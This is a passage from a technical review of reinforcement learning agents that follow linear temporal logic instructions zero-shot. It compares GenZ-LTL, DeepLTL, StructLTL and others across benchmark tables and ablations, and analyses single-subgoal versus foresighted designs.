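An automaton can contain subgoals that are impossible in a given environment. For ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta), the agent may go to magenta or to a place where blue and green overlap. If no such place exists, an agent that chooses the second option will search until time runs out. The skill machine that looked for coffee and office in one place failed in the same way.

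GenZ-LTL gives each subgoal a time limit somewhat longer than the longest time any subgoal took at the end of training. When the limit passes, it marks the subgoal as impossible and tries the best of the others. The failed attempt doesn't violate the specification, because the agent has respected the avoid set throughout. In a test with the formula above, the blue and green zones didn't overlap, and both were closer to the robot than magenta. The robot usually looked for an overlap first, then gave up and went to magenta. The comparison agents mostly got stuck.

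The agent can't use a time limit to tell an impossible subgoal from a slow one, so in an unusually large environment it might abandon subgoals it could have completed. If it runs out of subgoals to try, it reports failure, even though a different sequence might satisfy the specification.

### How well GenZ-LTL performs

*One Subgoal at a Time* compares GenZ-LTL with GCRL-LTL and with agents that receive more of the task. DeepLTL, by Jackermeier and Abate, receives a whole sequence of subgoals. RAD embeddings are the automaton encodings of Yalcinkaya and colleagues. All agents trained for 15 million steps. Each cell gives the success rate followed by the violation rate. Both are averaged over four formulas, with five training runs and 100 episodes per run for each formula.

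| Test formulas | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | RAD embeddings | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, from earlier work | 0.87, 0.03 | 0.87, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.04 | 0.98, 0.00 |
| LetterWorld, longer and stricter | 0.65, 0.11 | 0.76, 0.01 | 0.82, 0.07 | 0.95, 0.00 |
| ZoneEnv, from earlier work | 0.88, 0.05 | 0.91, 0.04 | 0.94, 0.04 | 0.99, 0.01 |
| ZoneEnv, longer and stricter | 0.70, 0.09 | 0.87, 0.03 | 0.70, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.01 |

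GenZ-LTL's success rate barely fell on the harder formulas, while the others lost between 4 and 24 percentage points. LTL2Action fell from 0.62 to 0.24 in LetterWorld. GCRL-LTL's success rate fell too, even though its policy also receives one subgoal at a time, so that design alone doesn't prevent the drop. Its violations are consistent with the weakness of the threshold rule, and about 21% of its episodes on the harder ZoneEnv formulas ran out of time.

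GenZ-LTL wasn't always the fastest. On the ZoneEnv formulas from earlier work, it took 255 steps on average, while DeepLTL took 220. *One Subgoal at a Time* suggests that DeepLTL had probably encountered those subgoal sequences in training. On the longer formulas, GenZ-LTL was faster, taking 409 steps compared with DeepLTL's 505.

The hard constraint matters most in tasks that never end. One ZoneEnv task was to keep visiting blue and green without touching yellow or magenta, in episodes ten times as long as in training.

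| Agent | Rounds completed, in episodes without a violation | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 55 | 7% |
| DeepLTL | 30 | 39% |
| GCRL-LTL | 30 | 37% |

If the risk is the same in every round, these numbers amount to a violation in about 0.13% of rounds for GenZ-LTL and 1.6% for DeepLTL. This is a large improvement, but an agent with any fixed risk per round still has zero probability of strictly satisfying the formula if it runs forever.

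The largest difference appeared when a four-legged robot replaced the simple one. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 95% of episodes on the formulas from earlier work and 93% on the harder ones, compared with 9% and 0% for DeepLTL. The robot also had to avoid falling on its head, which GenZ-LTL treated as another hard constraint. The paper attributes DeepLTL's low success rates to its never learning to walk properly, so the comparison is only weak evidence about generalization to new specifications.

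The comparison favours GenZ-LTL in two ways. All agents had to take a fixed action in each state, whereas Jackermeier and Abate let DeepLTL sample its actions in LetterWorld. Sampling raises both DeepLTL's success rate and its violation rate there. Only GenZ-LTL had the reduced observation.

An ablation, which removes one component at a time, helps separate the causes. The forbidden zone lay directly between the robot and its target. GenZ-LTL without the observation reduction was still safer than DeepLTL, and adding the reduction improved it further. But each task consisted of a single reach-avoid subgoal, so there was no later subgoal to see. The results support the hard constraint and the reduction, but they don't establish that showing the policy only one subgoal is better than showing it several, because no agent in the comparison combined both components with a view of the whole sequence.

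### Where one subgoal ends and the next begins

A policy that handles every subgoal well can still fail at a sequence of them. Let Eᵢ be the set of states in which the agent may complete subgoal i. The design works only if the agent can complete subgoal i + 1, without violating it, from every state in Eᵢ. Training on subgoal i doesn't encourage this, because the policy receives its reward when the agent completes subgoal i and has no information about the next subgoal.

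Suppose the task is to reach blue, then green, without touching yellow, and the nearest blue zone borders a yellow one. A fast robot may reach blue without touching yellow, then slide into yellow because it can't brake in time. The avoid set applies during both subgoals, but the robot can satisfy the first in a state where no action can prevent it from violating the second. The trap at the coffee is the extreme case, in which the next subgoal becomes permanently impossible.

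Each of these agents handles the handover differently. Skill Machines avoids the problem by assuming global reachability. GCRL-LTL estimates the difficulty of each handover in advance, but only as an average over the ways the agent might arrive. During training, GenZ-LTL starts each new subgoal from where the last one ended, so its policy learns to start from such states, including those where the robot is moving fast. It skips new subgoals that the current position already satisfies or violates. The policy therefore practices recovering from awkward handovers but not preventing them.

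Errors also accumulate. If the agent completes each subgoal with probability at least 1 − ε from every state in which the previous one can end, it completes n subgoals in a row with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01 and n = 12, that is about 0.89. The bound depends on the length of the sequence but not on whether the agent has seen it before. GenZ-LTL kept a high success rate in ZoneEnv with up to 12 goals in a row and time limits twice as long as usual. Those layouts are open, with two zones of each colour and few ways to get trapped, so nearly every state is a reasonable place to begin the next subgoal.

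## Taking later subgoals into account

In a small grid world designed by Vaezipoor and colleagues, an agent stands in front of two rooms. One has a blue square and a red square, and the other has a blue square and a green square. Each door locks as soon as the agent goes through it, so the agent can visit only one room per episode. Its task is either F(blue ∧ F red) ("go to blue, then to red") or F(blue ∧ F green), with equal probability.

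A myopic agent pursues the subgoal "reach blue" first, without accounting for later subgoals, and succeeds in half the episodes. LTL2Action, which encodes the whole remaining formula, learned to choose the right room every time.

### Why a better single-subgoal policy doesn't help

Until the agent reaches blue, a single-subgoal policy receives the same input under both tasks. It therefore enters the room with the red square with the same probability p under both. It can complete the first task with probability at most p and the second with probability at most 1 − p, so its average success rate is at most

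½p + ½(1 − p) = ½.

More training, a larger network or a memory of past steps would not raise this limit, because the policy never receives the information that distinguishes the two tasks. A better planner would not help either, because each task's automaton has only one useful route ("blue, then red" or "blue, then green").

A more precise vocabulary, with a separate proposition for each of the two blue squares, would solve the problem because the planner could then specify the right one. But somebody would have to foresee that the difference matters and supply a detector for it.

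*Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (Xu and Fekri, 2022) calls this problem lossy symbolic observation, meaning that one symbol can stand for several states. In its example, an agent has to collect wood, then a diamond, then an axe. There are two pieces of wood, and the nearer one leads to a longer route overall. A myopic agent takes the nearer piece and fails if the episode ends after 12 steps.

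Their solution is to train a skill for each subgoal that also receives the sequence ξ of subgoals still to come. Let Q(s, a; ξ) be the value of taking action a in state s, with r the immediate reward and s′ the next state. Training moves this value towards

- r + γ V(s′; ξ), if the action completes the current subgoal;
- r + γ max Q(s′, a′; ξ) over the next actions a′, if it doesn't.

V(s′; ξ) estimates the return from completing the remaining subgoals from s′. The value of reaching a piece of wood is therefore the return the agent can still achieve from there. In three environments, including one with locked corridors and keys, the agent whose skills lacked this information learned quickly at first but had the lowest final performance of the four agents that Xu and Fekri compared.

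### DeepLTL: from the automaton to an action

DeepLTL, the agent developed by Jackermeier and Abate, has one policy that takes a whole sequence of reach-avoid subgoals as input. The policy trains on random sequences and never receives a formula. A counter records which subgoal is current. The agent earns +1 when it completes the last subgoal and −1 if it reaches something the current subgoal forbids. Either outcome ends the episode. Completing an intermediate subgoal earns nothing, so the best way to complete it depends on the subgoals that follow.

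A curriculum introduces harder sequences gradually. In LetterWorld, the agent starts with single subgoals such as "reach a, avoid b". Once it succeeds 95% of the time, it gets subgoals with up to two letters to choose from and up to two to avoid. Two-step sequences come next, then three-step sequences with up to three letters to avoid at each step. Without the curriculum, the agent learned more slowly and its results varied more between training runs.

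The formula (¬blue U (green ∨ yellow)) ∧ F magenta shows what happens at test time. The robot has to reach green or yellow without touching blue first, and it has to visit magenta at some point. If zones don't overlap, the automaton is:

| State | ∅ | {blue} | {green} or {yellow} | {magenta} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀: nothing done | q₀ | q₄ | q₁ | q₂ |
| q₁: green or yellow done | q₁ | q₁ | q₁ | q₃ |
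| q₂: magenta done | q₂ | q₄ | q₃ | q₂ |
| q₃: all done (accepting) | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ |
| q₄: failed | q₄ | q₄ | q₄ | q₄ |

DeepLTL then proceeds as follows:

1. The search described in the section on monitors finds two ways to succeed. The robot can reach green or yellow while avoiding blue, and then magenta. Or it can reach magenta while avoiding blue, and then green or yellow while still avoiding blue.
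2. The value function V(s, σ), which DeepLTL learned along with the policy, estimates how promising each sequence σ is in the current layout. If the estimates are 0.60 for the first and 0.35 for the second, DeepLTL selects the first.
3. An encoder turns each set A of assignments into the vector e_A = ρ(Σ φ(a)), summing over the assignments a in A. Here φ(a) is a learned vector for each assignment and ρ is a small neural network. Because the encoder uses a sum, the order of the assignments doesn't matter.
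4. For each subgoal, DeepLTL joins the vectors of the reach set and the avoid set. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network, reads the results from the last subgoal to the first. It reads the current subgoal last because that subgoal matters most for the next action.
5. The policy combines the GRU's output with the observation and produces a probability distribution over steering and acceleration, from which the robot draws its action.

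Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the automaton changes state. For example, when the robot enters yellow, the automaton moves to q₁, and the policy receives the single remaining subgoal, "reach magenta".

In this example, the value function determines only whether magenta comes first or second. Green and yellow both lead to q₁, so they belong to the same reach set, and the policy itself chooses between them. Jackermeier and Abate tested this formula in a layout where the ban on blue made yellow the safer choice. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6% of episodes and LTL2Action in 50.2%. GCRL-LTL succeeded in only 9.2%, because its planner chose green and took the ban on blue into account only once the robot was on its way.

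### How well DeepLTL performs

Jackermeier and Abate compared the three agents on 16 finite-horizon formulas. Besides LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, they used FlatWorld, a plane with overlapping coloured regions where several propositions can be true at once. The table gives averages over the formulas for each environment. Step counts cover successful episodes only.

| Environment | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
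|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, success rate | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| LetterWorld, steps | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| ZoneEnv, success rate | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| ZoneEnv, steps | 334 | 347 | 227 |
| FlatWorld, success rate | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.97 |

Step counts in LetterWorld are better evidence than those in ZoneEnv that taking later subgoals into account saves time. In ZoneEnv, GCRL-LTL can only choose among four pretrained movement skills, which might slow it down whatever its plan. LetterWorld is a grid, so that restriction doesn't apply, but GCRL-LTL still took about 70% more steps than DeepLTL. Some of those extra steps may be due to GCRL-LTL's separate rule for avoidance.

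In ZoneEnv, DeepLTL and the RAD embeddings of Yalcinkaya and colleagues had similar success rates on tasks with small automata, but DeepLTL usually needed about a third fewer steps. On two tasks with automata of 15 and 19 states, DeepLTL succeeded in 92% and 94% of episodes, compared with 65% and 66% for RAD embeddings. Those automata are larger than any the RAD encoder was trained on, whereas DeepLTL receives only a path through them.

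Tasks that never end have an infinite sequence of subgoals, which DeepLTL cuts off after a fixed number of passes through the accepting loop. In ZoneEnv, it completed 4.2 rounds of "keep visiting blue and green" per episode, compared with 3.1 for GCRL-LTL. In LetterWorld, it completed 17.8 rounds of one recurring task, compared with 6.7 for GCRL-LTL.

On the task FG blue ("settle in blue forever"), DeepLTL's robot stayed in blue for an average of 563 steps after taking the automaton's jump, compared with 266 for GCRL-LTL. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GCRL-LTL, which has no mechanism for deciding when to jump. Jackermeier and Abate made it jump when the robot first entered the zone, when it may still have been moving too fast to stop. The averages also don't show how often either robot stayed until the end of the episode, which is the closest a finite test can come to staying forever.

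A simple recurrent network seems to be enough to read these sequences, which are short, typically 2 to 15 subgoals. When Jackermeier and Abate replaced the recurrent network, a GRU, with a Transformer that had more than five times as many parameters, success rates on six ZoneEnv formulas fell from 0.90–0.98 to 0.46–0.93.

### StructLTL: subgoals as Boolean formulas

DeepLTL learns a separate vector φ(a) for every assignment. This works when only one proposition is true at a time. When many can be true together, the number of assignments grows exponentially, and the vector for {crate, region A} has no built-in connection to the vector for {crate, region B}.

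StructLTL, the agent introduced in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, replaces each list of assignments with the shortest equivalent Boolean formula. The formula is always an "or" of one or more "and" clauses, such as (a ∧ ¬c) ∨ b, and the encoder has the same two levels:

1. Each proposition has a learned vector. For a negated proposition such as ¬c, the vector of c passes through a learned layer that represents "not".
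2. Within each clause, the encoder adds the vectors and passes the sum through a small network f_∧.
3. It then adds the results for all clauses and passes the sum through a second network f_∨.

The vector for *a* is therefore the same in every formula that mentions *a*. The 2025 workshop version of *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* instead used a graph network on the formula's syntax tree. In the later experiments, such a network learned quickly at first but did not sustain its performance, and the two-level encoder did better.

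StructLTL also moves some decisions from the policy to the value function. For the subgoal "green or yellow", StructLTL creates one sequence for green and another for yellow, then uses the value function to choose between them. Its avoid condition covers only assignments that make the task impossible or return the automaton to an earlier state on the path. StructLTL therefore doesn't need DeepLTL's learned filter to select which prohibitions to keep.

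To take later subgoals into account, StructLTL uses attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes from its inputs. Let zᵢ be the vector for subgoal i, which joins the encodings of its reach and avoid conditions. The weight of subgoal i is proportional to

exp( score(z₁, zᵢ) − m(i − 1) ),

where the score is a learned measure of how relevant subgoal i is to the current one, and m is a fixed penalty for distance. The encoder adds the weighted average to z₁, so the policy receives the current subgoal modified by those that follow.

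The penalty greatly reduces the initial weight of later subgoals. In the coloured zones, where m = 0.5, the second subgoal starts with 61% of the weight of the first if their scores are equal, and the twelfth with 0.4%. In the warehouse, the other test environment, m = 5, so even the second subgoal starts with only 0.7%. The learned scores can offset the penalty, but StructLTL's good results in the warehouse are probably due more to its Boolean formulas than to taking later subgoals into account.

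### Longer sequences and larger conjunctions

StructLTL was trained on sequences of at most two subgoals, except for tasks that required it to stay somewhere. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* reports high success rates, above those of the other agents, on nested formulas with up to 12 goals. The distance penalty makes remote subgoals nearly irrelevant, and the automaton brings them closer as the agent makes progress, so a long sequence resembles a short one. As with LTL2Action, this success doesn't mean that the agent plans 12 goals ahead.

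The warehouse is a harder test of generalization. The robot carries crates and vases between two regions and a door area, and being in a region and carrying an object are separate propositions that can be true at the same time. In this experiment, the agents trained on conjunctions of at most two conditions, such as crate ∧ vase, and were then tested on conjunctions of three. The table shows the range of average success rates over the three locations. GenZ-LTL ran without its observation reduction, which doesn't apply in the warehouse.

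| Test task | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be at a given location while carrying a crate and a vase | 0.70–0.78 | 0.57–0.77 | 0.95–0.97 |
| The same, then put both down without leaving | 0.04–0.12 | 0.45–0.65 | 0.77–0.96 |

StructLTL's encoder can add three familiar vectors as easily as two. DeepLTL did better on the first kind of task than one might expect from an agent with a separate vector for every assignment. This is probably because its training subgoal "crate and vase" lists every assignment in which the robot holds both objects, including those at each location. The new targets had therefore appeared in its training, but only as parts of larger sets.

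The differences on the second kind of task are large, but results varied considerably between training runs. StructLTL's 95% confidence interval for the door area runs from 0.56 to 0.93. In the warehouse, GenZ-LTL did better than StructLTL on a task that required the robot to visit all three locations in order without picking up any object before reaching the first, succeeding in 93% of episodes compared with 80%.

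### One subgoal or several?

Vaezipoor and colleagues expected that myopic agents might generalize better, since a single subgoal is easier to learn than a whole formula, but their experiments did not show this. *One Subgoal at a Time* argues for single subgoals on similar grounds, and its agent, GenZ-LTL, outperformed DeepLTL on longer and stricter formulas. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* reports the opposite for tasks that require foresight. In each paper, the authors' own agent did better in tests they chose themselves.

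The second paper's experiments use ZoneEnv-NM, which adds one rule to ZoneEnv. Once the robot enters a purple zone, the green zones vanish until the next episode. The table averages success rates over five formulas that the robot can complete in any sensible order and three that require visiting green before purple.

| Formulas | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL without observation reduction | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
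|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No need to visit green before purple | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Green must come before purple | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |

On the first group, GenZ-LTL does as well as StructLTL, which is consistent with the results in *One Subgoal at a Time*. Without its observation reduction, GenZ-LTL does about as well as DeepLTL, so its advantage over DeepLTL in these tasks seems to come from the simpler observation, not from showing the policy only one subgoal.

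On the second group, GenZ-LTL succeeds in 49% to 65% of episodes, depending on the formula, and StructLTL succeeds in 92% to 94%. Giving an agent the whole task isn't sufficient, since LTL2Action takes the full formula as input and performs worst.

GenZ-LTL's failures follow the pattern expected of an agent that chooses at random among the colours that currently count as progress, without considering what purple does. For F purple ∧ F green, such an agent would start with green half the time. For (¬red U (yellow ∧ F green)) ∧ F purple, it would have to pick yellow over purple and then green over purple, so it would succeed a quarter of the time. The table compares these predictions with the measured success rates for the three formulas above and four from a separate experiment.

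| Formula | Random choice | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F purple ∧ F green | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| F((purple ∨ red) ∧ F green) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| F(green ∧ (¬red U yellow)) ∧ F purple | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| F purple ∧ F green ∧ F yellow ∧ F red | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| F(yellow ∨ purple ∨ red) ∧ (¬yellow U green) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
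| (¬red U (yellow ∧ F green)) ∧ F purple | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| F purple ∧ F(red ∧ F(yellow ∧ (¬red U green))) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.81 |

GenZ-LTL tends to choose whichever zone is easiest to reach next. In a random layout, that zone is as likely to be purple as any other colour. The robot is good at reaching zones, and almost all its failures come from visiting them in the wrong order.

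*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* goes too far in concluding that methods that split a task into subgoals cannot do this kind of reasoning. A planner that estimates how hard it is to reach green after purple, as GCRL-LTL's does, could in principle put green first and still give the policy one subgoal at a time. The experiments in ZoneEnv-NM did not include GCRL-LTL.

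However, even a perfect planner would leave some cases unsolved. For F((purple ∨ red) ∧ F green), it would choose red first, but the robot might drive through purple on the way. The formula doesn't forbid this, so the subgoal "reach red" includes no instruction to avoid purple. Only a policy that also receives "then green" can learn to go around purple. The locked rooms are another such case, because there the policy alone decides which blue square to visit.

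What decides between the two designs is whether the way an agent completes one subgoal affects its chances of completing the rest. Let W(s) be the probability that the agent completes the rest of the task from the state s in which it finishes the first subgoal. If two agents finish the first subgoal equally often, the one with foresight can gain at most

max W(s) − min W(s),

taken over the states in which the first subgoal can end. In the locked rooms this difference is 1. In ordinary ZoneEnv it is close to 0, since a robot can get from almost any zone to any other, and the remaining benefit of foresight is a shorter route.

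GenZ-LTL was faster than StructLTL on all eight formulas in the first comparison, taking 179 steps instead of 222 on one of them. Its speed also depends on the observation reduction, since without it GenZ-LTL was slower than StructLTL on all eight. Where green must come before purple, the comparison favours GenZ-LTL because the averages include only successful episodes, which mostly come from layouts where the easiest next zone happened to be the right one.

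The clearest evidence that considering later subgoals helps comes from an ablation of StructLTL in ZoneEnv-NM that changed only how the agent handled subgoals. A version that received only the current subgoal learned quickly and then stopped improving. A version with a GRU ended up performing better, and one with attention performed best.

### When the value estimate is wrong

DeepLTL and StructLTL follow the sequence with the highest estimated value, so errors in the estimates can lead them to choose a bad sequence. For F purple ∧ F green ∧ F yellow ∧ F red, there are 24 possible orders, and the 12 that put purple before green are impossible to complete. The agent fails if one of those 12 has the highest estimate. Picking the highest of many estimates also tends to favour sequences whose estimates are too high.

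The value function learns how reaching purple affects reaching green from training sequences that contain one and then the other. In ZoneEnv-NM, it trained on sequences of at most two goals, so it has to extrapolate when it compares sequences of four. This may partly explain why DeepLTL succeeds in 90% of episodes on F purple ∧ F green but only 78% on the four-colour version.

The agent reconsiders its subgoal only when the automaton changes state. If it picks an impossible subgoal, the automaton may never change state, and the agent may keep pursuing that subgoal until time runs out. GenZ-LTL guards against this with a time limit for each subgoal, but DeepLTL and StructLTL have no such limit.

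A wrong estimate can also cause a violation. An agent that underestimates the danger of a blue zone might choose a target behind it and touch blue on the way. For tasks such as (FG a) ∨ F b, an agent might commit to staying at a when it is unable to, and it can't undo that jump in the automaton.

Even an exact estimate can favour a faster but less reliable sequence, because the values are discounted.

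An agent that selects a poor sequence because of these errors is still attempting the task it was given, since every sequence that the search extracts from the automaton is a way to satisfy the formula. DeepLTL's filter is an exception, because a wrong estimate can make it drop "avoid blue", and the policy then pursues a task that differs from the specification.

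## Measured success on specifications outside the training distribution

Most results so far come from researchers who tested their own agent on formulas they chose. In SpecRLBench, Guo and colleagues ran LTL2Action, GCRL-LTL, RAD embeddings, DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL on a shared set of formulas. All five agents trained for 15 million steps with policy networks of the same size. The results average five training runs with 100 episodes each.

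The benchmark has 19 environment variants, based on LetterWorld, ZoneEnv and a three-dimensional environment in which a robot arm moves its gripper among coloured regions. The same four researchers developed GenZ-LTL, which had the highest success rate in every comparison below.

### What "out of distribution" means here

Guo and colleagues call a formula in-distribution if it comes from the distribution used for training, and out-of-distribution if it is unseen during training. These definitions are loose because a new formula from the training distribution is also unseen, and because the five agents train on different distributions. LTL2Action trains on formulas, RAD embeddings on automata, DeepLTL on sequences of subgoals, GenZ-LTL on single subgoals, and GCRL-LTL on single propositions.

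The formulas themselves show the difference more clearly. Each environment has five in-distribution formulas with two or three goals each, such as

¬(a ∨ b) U (c ∧ (¬(d ∨ e) U f)),

and five out-of-distribution formulas with five goals each, such as

¬(c ∨ d) U (e ∧ (¬f U (g ∧ F(h ∧ (¬i U (j ∧ F k)))))).

The main difference is therefore length. The policies in GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL receive one goal or subgoal at a time, so a five-goal formula contains little that was not in their training.

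### Success, violation and timeout rates

Each cell gives the success rate, the violation rate and the timeout rate, which is whatever remains after subtracting the other two from 1.

| Environment and formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | RAD embeddings | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, in-distribution | 0.59, 0.13, 0.28 | 0.76, 0.07, 0.17 | 0.91, 0.08, 0.01 | 0.83, 0.03, 0.14 | 0.98, 0.00, 0.02 |
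| LetterWorld, out-of-distribution | 0.01, 0.23, 0.76 | 0.66, 0.10, 0.24 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.03, 0.27 | 0.94, 0.00, 0.06 |
| ZoneEnv, in-distribution | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.85, 0.09, 0.06 | 0.92, 0.06, 0.02 | 0.84, 0.09, 0.07 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
| ZoneEnv, out-of-distribution | 0.04, 0.40, 0.56 | 0.63, 0.11, 0.26 | 0.69, 0.15, 0.16 | 0.71, 0.13, 0.16 | 0.96, 0.01, 0.03 |
| Arm, in-distribution | 0.37, 0.13, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.10, 0.00 | 0.96, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
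| Arm, out-of-distribution | 0.00, 0.53, 0.47 | 0.82, 0.17, 0.01 | 0.75, 0.02, 0.23 | 0.95, 0.02, 0.03 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

Guo and colleagues emphasize that success falls and violations rise on the longer formulas. But in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, most of the drop in success came from timeouts. DeepLTL's success rate in LetterWorld fell by 13 percentage points while its violation rate stayed at 3%. In the arm environment, almost all of GCRL-LTL's drop in success came from violations.

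A timeout can mean that the agent was slow or that it was stuck. In ZoneEnv, which limits episodes to 1,000 steps, GCRL-LTL averaged 726 steps in its successful episodes on the longer formulas and RAD embeddings averaged 715, so some of their failed episodes would probably have succeeded with more time. But in LetterWorld, DeepLTL timed out in 27% of episodes even though its successful episodes took only 14 of the 75 available steps on average.

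Those agents were probably going in circles. *One Subgoal at a Time* evaluates every agent with a fixed action for each situation. If SpecRLBench does the same, a memoryless agent that returns to a square at the same stage of its task will repeat its loop until time runs out.

### How much of the drop comes from length alone?

Even an agent that interprets every formula correctly will fail more often on longer ones, because each added goal is another chance to fail. If it completes each goal with probability p, its success rate over n goals is pⁿ. The in-distribution formulas have 2.6 goals on average, so a success rate of S on them predicts a rate of about S^(5/2.6) on five-goal formulas.

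The table gives the predicted success rate, followed by the measured one.

| Agent | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.36, 0.01 | 0.35, 0.04 | 0.15, 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.59, 0.66 | 0.73, 0.63 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| RAD embeddings | 0.83, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.69 | 0.92, 0.75 |
| DeepLTL | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.72, 0.71 | 0.96, 0.95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.96 | 1.00, 1.00 |

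The predictions for DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL are within two percentage points of the measurements in every environment. Guo and colleagues attribute the drops to unfamiliar automata and longer subgoal sequences, but DeepLTL's results don't require that explanation. DeepLTL may handle each goal in a five-goal formula as well as it does in a three-goal one, and fail more often only because there are more goals.

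The success rates of the two agents that encode a whole formula or automaton fall more than specification length predicts. Timeouts may account for part of the gap for RAD embeddings in ZoneEnv. GCRL-LTL's shortfall there also seems to come from slowness, since its timeout rate rose from 6% to 26%. The predictions are rough because they treat goals as equally difficult and independent, but LTL2Action's results are too far below them for that to matter.

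### Why LTL2Action scored near 1 in one study and near 0 in another

In the experiments by Vaezipoor and colleagues, LTL2Action's total reward on avoidance formulas with six goals was 0.98 or 0.99, so its success rate was at least that high. In SpecRLBench, the success rate on five-goal formulas in LetterWorld was 0.01.

Much of this gap already appears on short formulas, where SpecRLBench reports 0.59. A bug in one group's code is also unlikely to explain it, because DeepLTL, by a separate group, measured an average of 0.62 for LTL2Action in LetterWorld on a different set of formulas.

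None of the ten LetterWorld formulas in SpecRLBench's comparison could come from the two grammars that Vaezipoor and colleagues used to generate tasks. Their grammar for avoidance tasks uses U but never F, and their grammar for partially ordered tasks uses F but never U or ¬. They tested agents on larger formulas from the same families. Nine of the SpecRLBench formulas combine F with U, and the remaining one forbids two letters at once with ¬(a ∨ b), where the avoidance grammar allows only one.

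The original agents were also trained differently, for 20 million steps on one task family at a time. The tasks ranged from a single goal to several parallel sequences, which Vaezipoor and colleagues describe as an implicit curriculum. Guo and colleagues trained for 15 million steps with the agents' original training code, but they don't list the formulas they trained LTL2Action on. Either they used one of the original grammars, in which case even the "in-distribution" formulas had a structure new to the agent, or they used a broader grammar, which gave the agent more operators to learn in fewer steps.

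Pretraining alone can't explain the gap, since the original graph network scored 0.98 on the six-goal avoidance formulas without it.

SpecRLBench also tests plain sequences such as F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)), which the original grammar for partially ordered tasks can produce. Guo and colleagues found that LTL2Action's success rate fell steadily as these sequences grew from two goals to ten, but the original agent scored 0.98 on tasks that combined two to four sequences of 15 goals each. Unfamiliar operators can't account for this difference, so the two agents must have differed in their training or in how the researchers ran them.

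The most likely cause is the training distribution. LTL2Action's encoder reads at most the first four goals of such a sequence, so an agent trained on five-goal sequences has already seen inputs like those from a 15-goal sequence, while an agent trained only on two or three goals hasn't. Unstable training may also contribute. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, LTL2Action's success rate on one ZoneEnv formula averaged 0.39 across five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

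To confirm this, somebody would have to train LTL2Action on longer formulas with mixed operators and rerun the benchmark. Until then, the 0.01 success rate is evidence about one trained agent and only weak evidence about formula encoders in general.

### More options and more prohibitions

Guo and colleagues also varied the number of alternatives at each step of a LetterWorld sequence. For example, F(a ∧ F c) becomes F((a ∨ b) ∧ F(c ∨ d)). Any trace that satisfies the first formula also satisfies the second, so an ideal agent can't do worse on the second.

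LTL2Action and DeepLTL tended to succeed less often as the number of alternatives grew, even though the task became easier. This drop must therefore come from how the agents handle the specification. It is the clearest sign in the benchmark that DeepLTL has some trouble with unfamiliar specifications, although its success on five-goal formulas falls no more than their length predicts.

When agents succeeded, they often needed fewer steps per goal, as expected when there are more places to go. But GCRL-LTL's step count barely changed, probably because its estimates of how hard each route is were not accurate enough for it to find the shortcuts.

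Adding prohibitions makes the task harder as well as the formula longer, because each additional forbidden letter blocks two more squares. Success rates fell for all agents, including GenZ-LTL, which kept the lowest violation rate. These results don't show whether the agents failed to understand the longer prohibition or failed to find a way around the blocked squares.

### Tasks that never end

The infinite-horizon tests include only the three agents that can handle such tasks. Every formula also forbids some regions permanently. Each cell gives the average number of visits to accepting states in episodes without a violation, followed by the violation rate.

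| Environment and task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, response | 6.2, 0.47 | 26.0, 0.21 | 60.5, 0.01 |
| LetterWorld, recurrence | 2.2, 0.56 | 13.0, 0.37 | 49.5, 0.03 |
| ZoneEnv, response | 30.4, 0.44 | 43.9, 0.32 | 55.8, 0.05 |
| ZoneEnv, recurrence | 30.3, 0.46 | 44.6, 0.34 | 54.9, 0.04 |
| ZoneEnv, persistence | 2,048, 0.23 | 7,039, 0.17 | 8,042, 0.04 |
| Arm, response | 9.6, 0.20 | 9.4, 0.06 | 13.1, 0.01 |
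| Arm, recurrence | 9.6, 0.25 | 8.4, 0.06 | 12.0, 0.00 |
| Arm, persistence | 1.9, 0.18 | 0.8, 0.03 | 1.0, 0.00 |

DeepLTL's violation rate in ZoneEnv is much higher on the endless tasks than on the finite formulas, but the agent is exposed to danger for much longer. On the recurrence tasks, which alternate between two colours, it has a violation rate of 34% over roughly 45 rounds, or about 0.5% per goal. On the short in-distribution formulas, the rate is 9% over 2.6 goals, or about 3.6% per goal. DeepLTL is therefore safer per goal on the endless tasks, perhaps because an agent that has found a safe route between two zones can keep using it.

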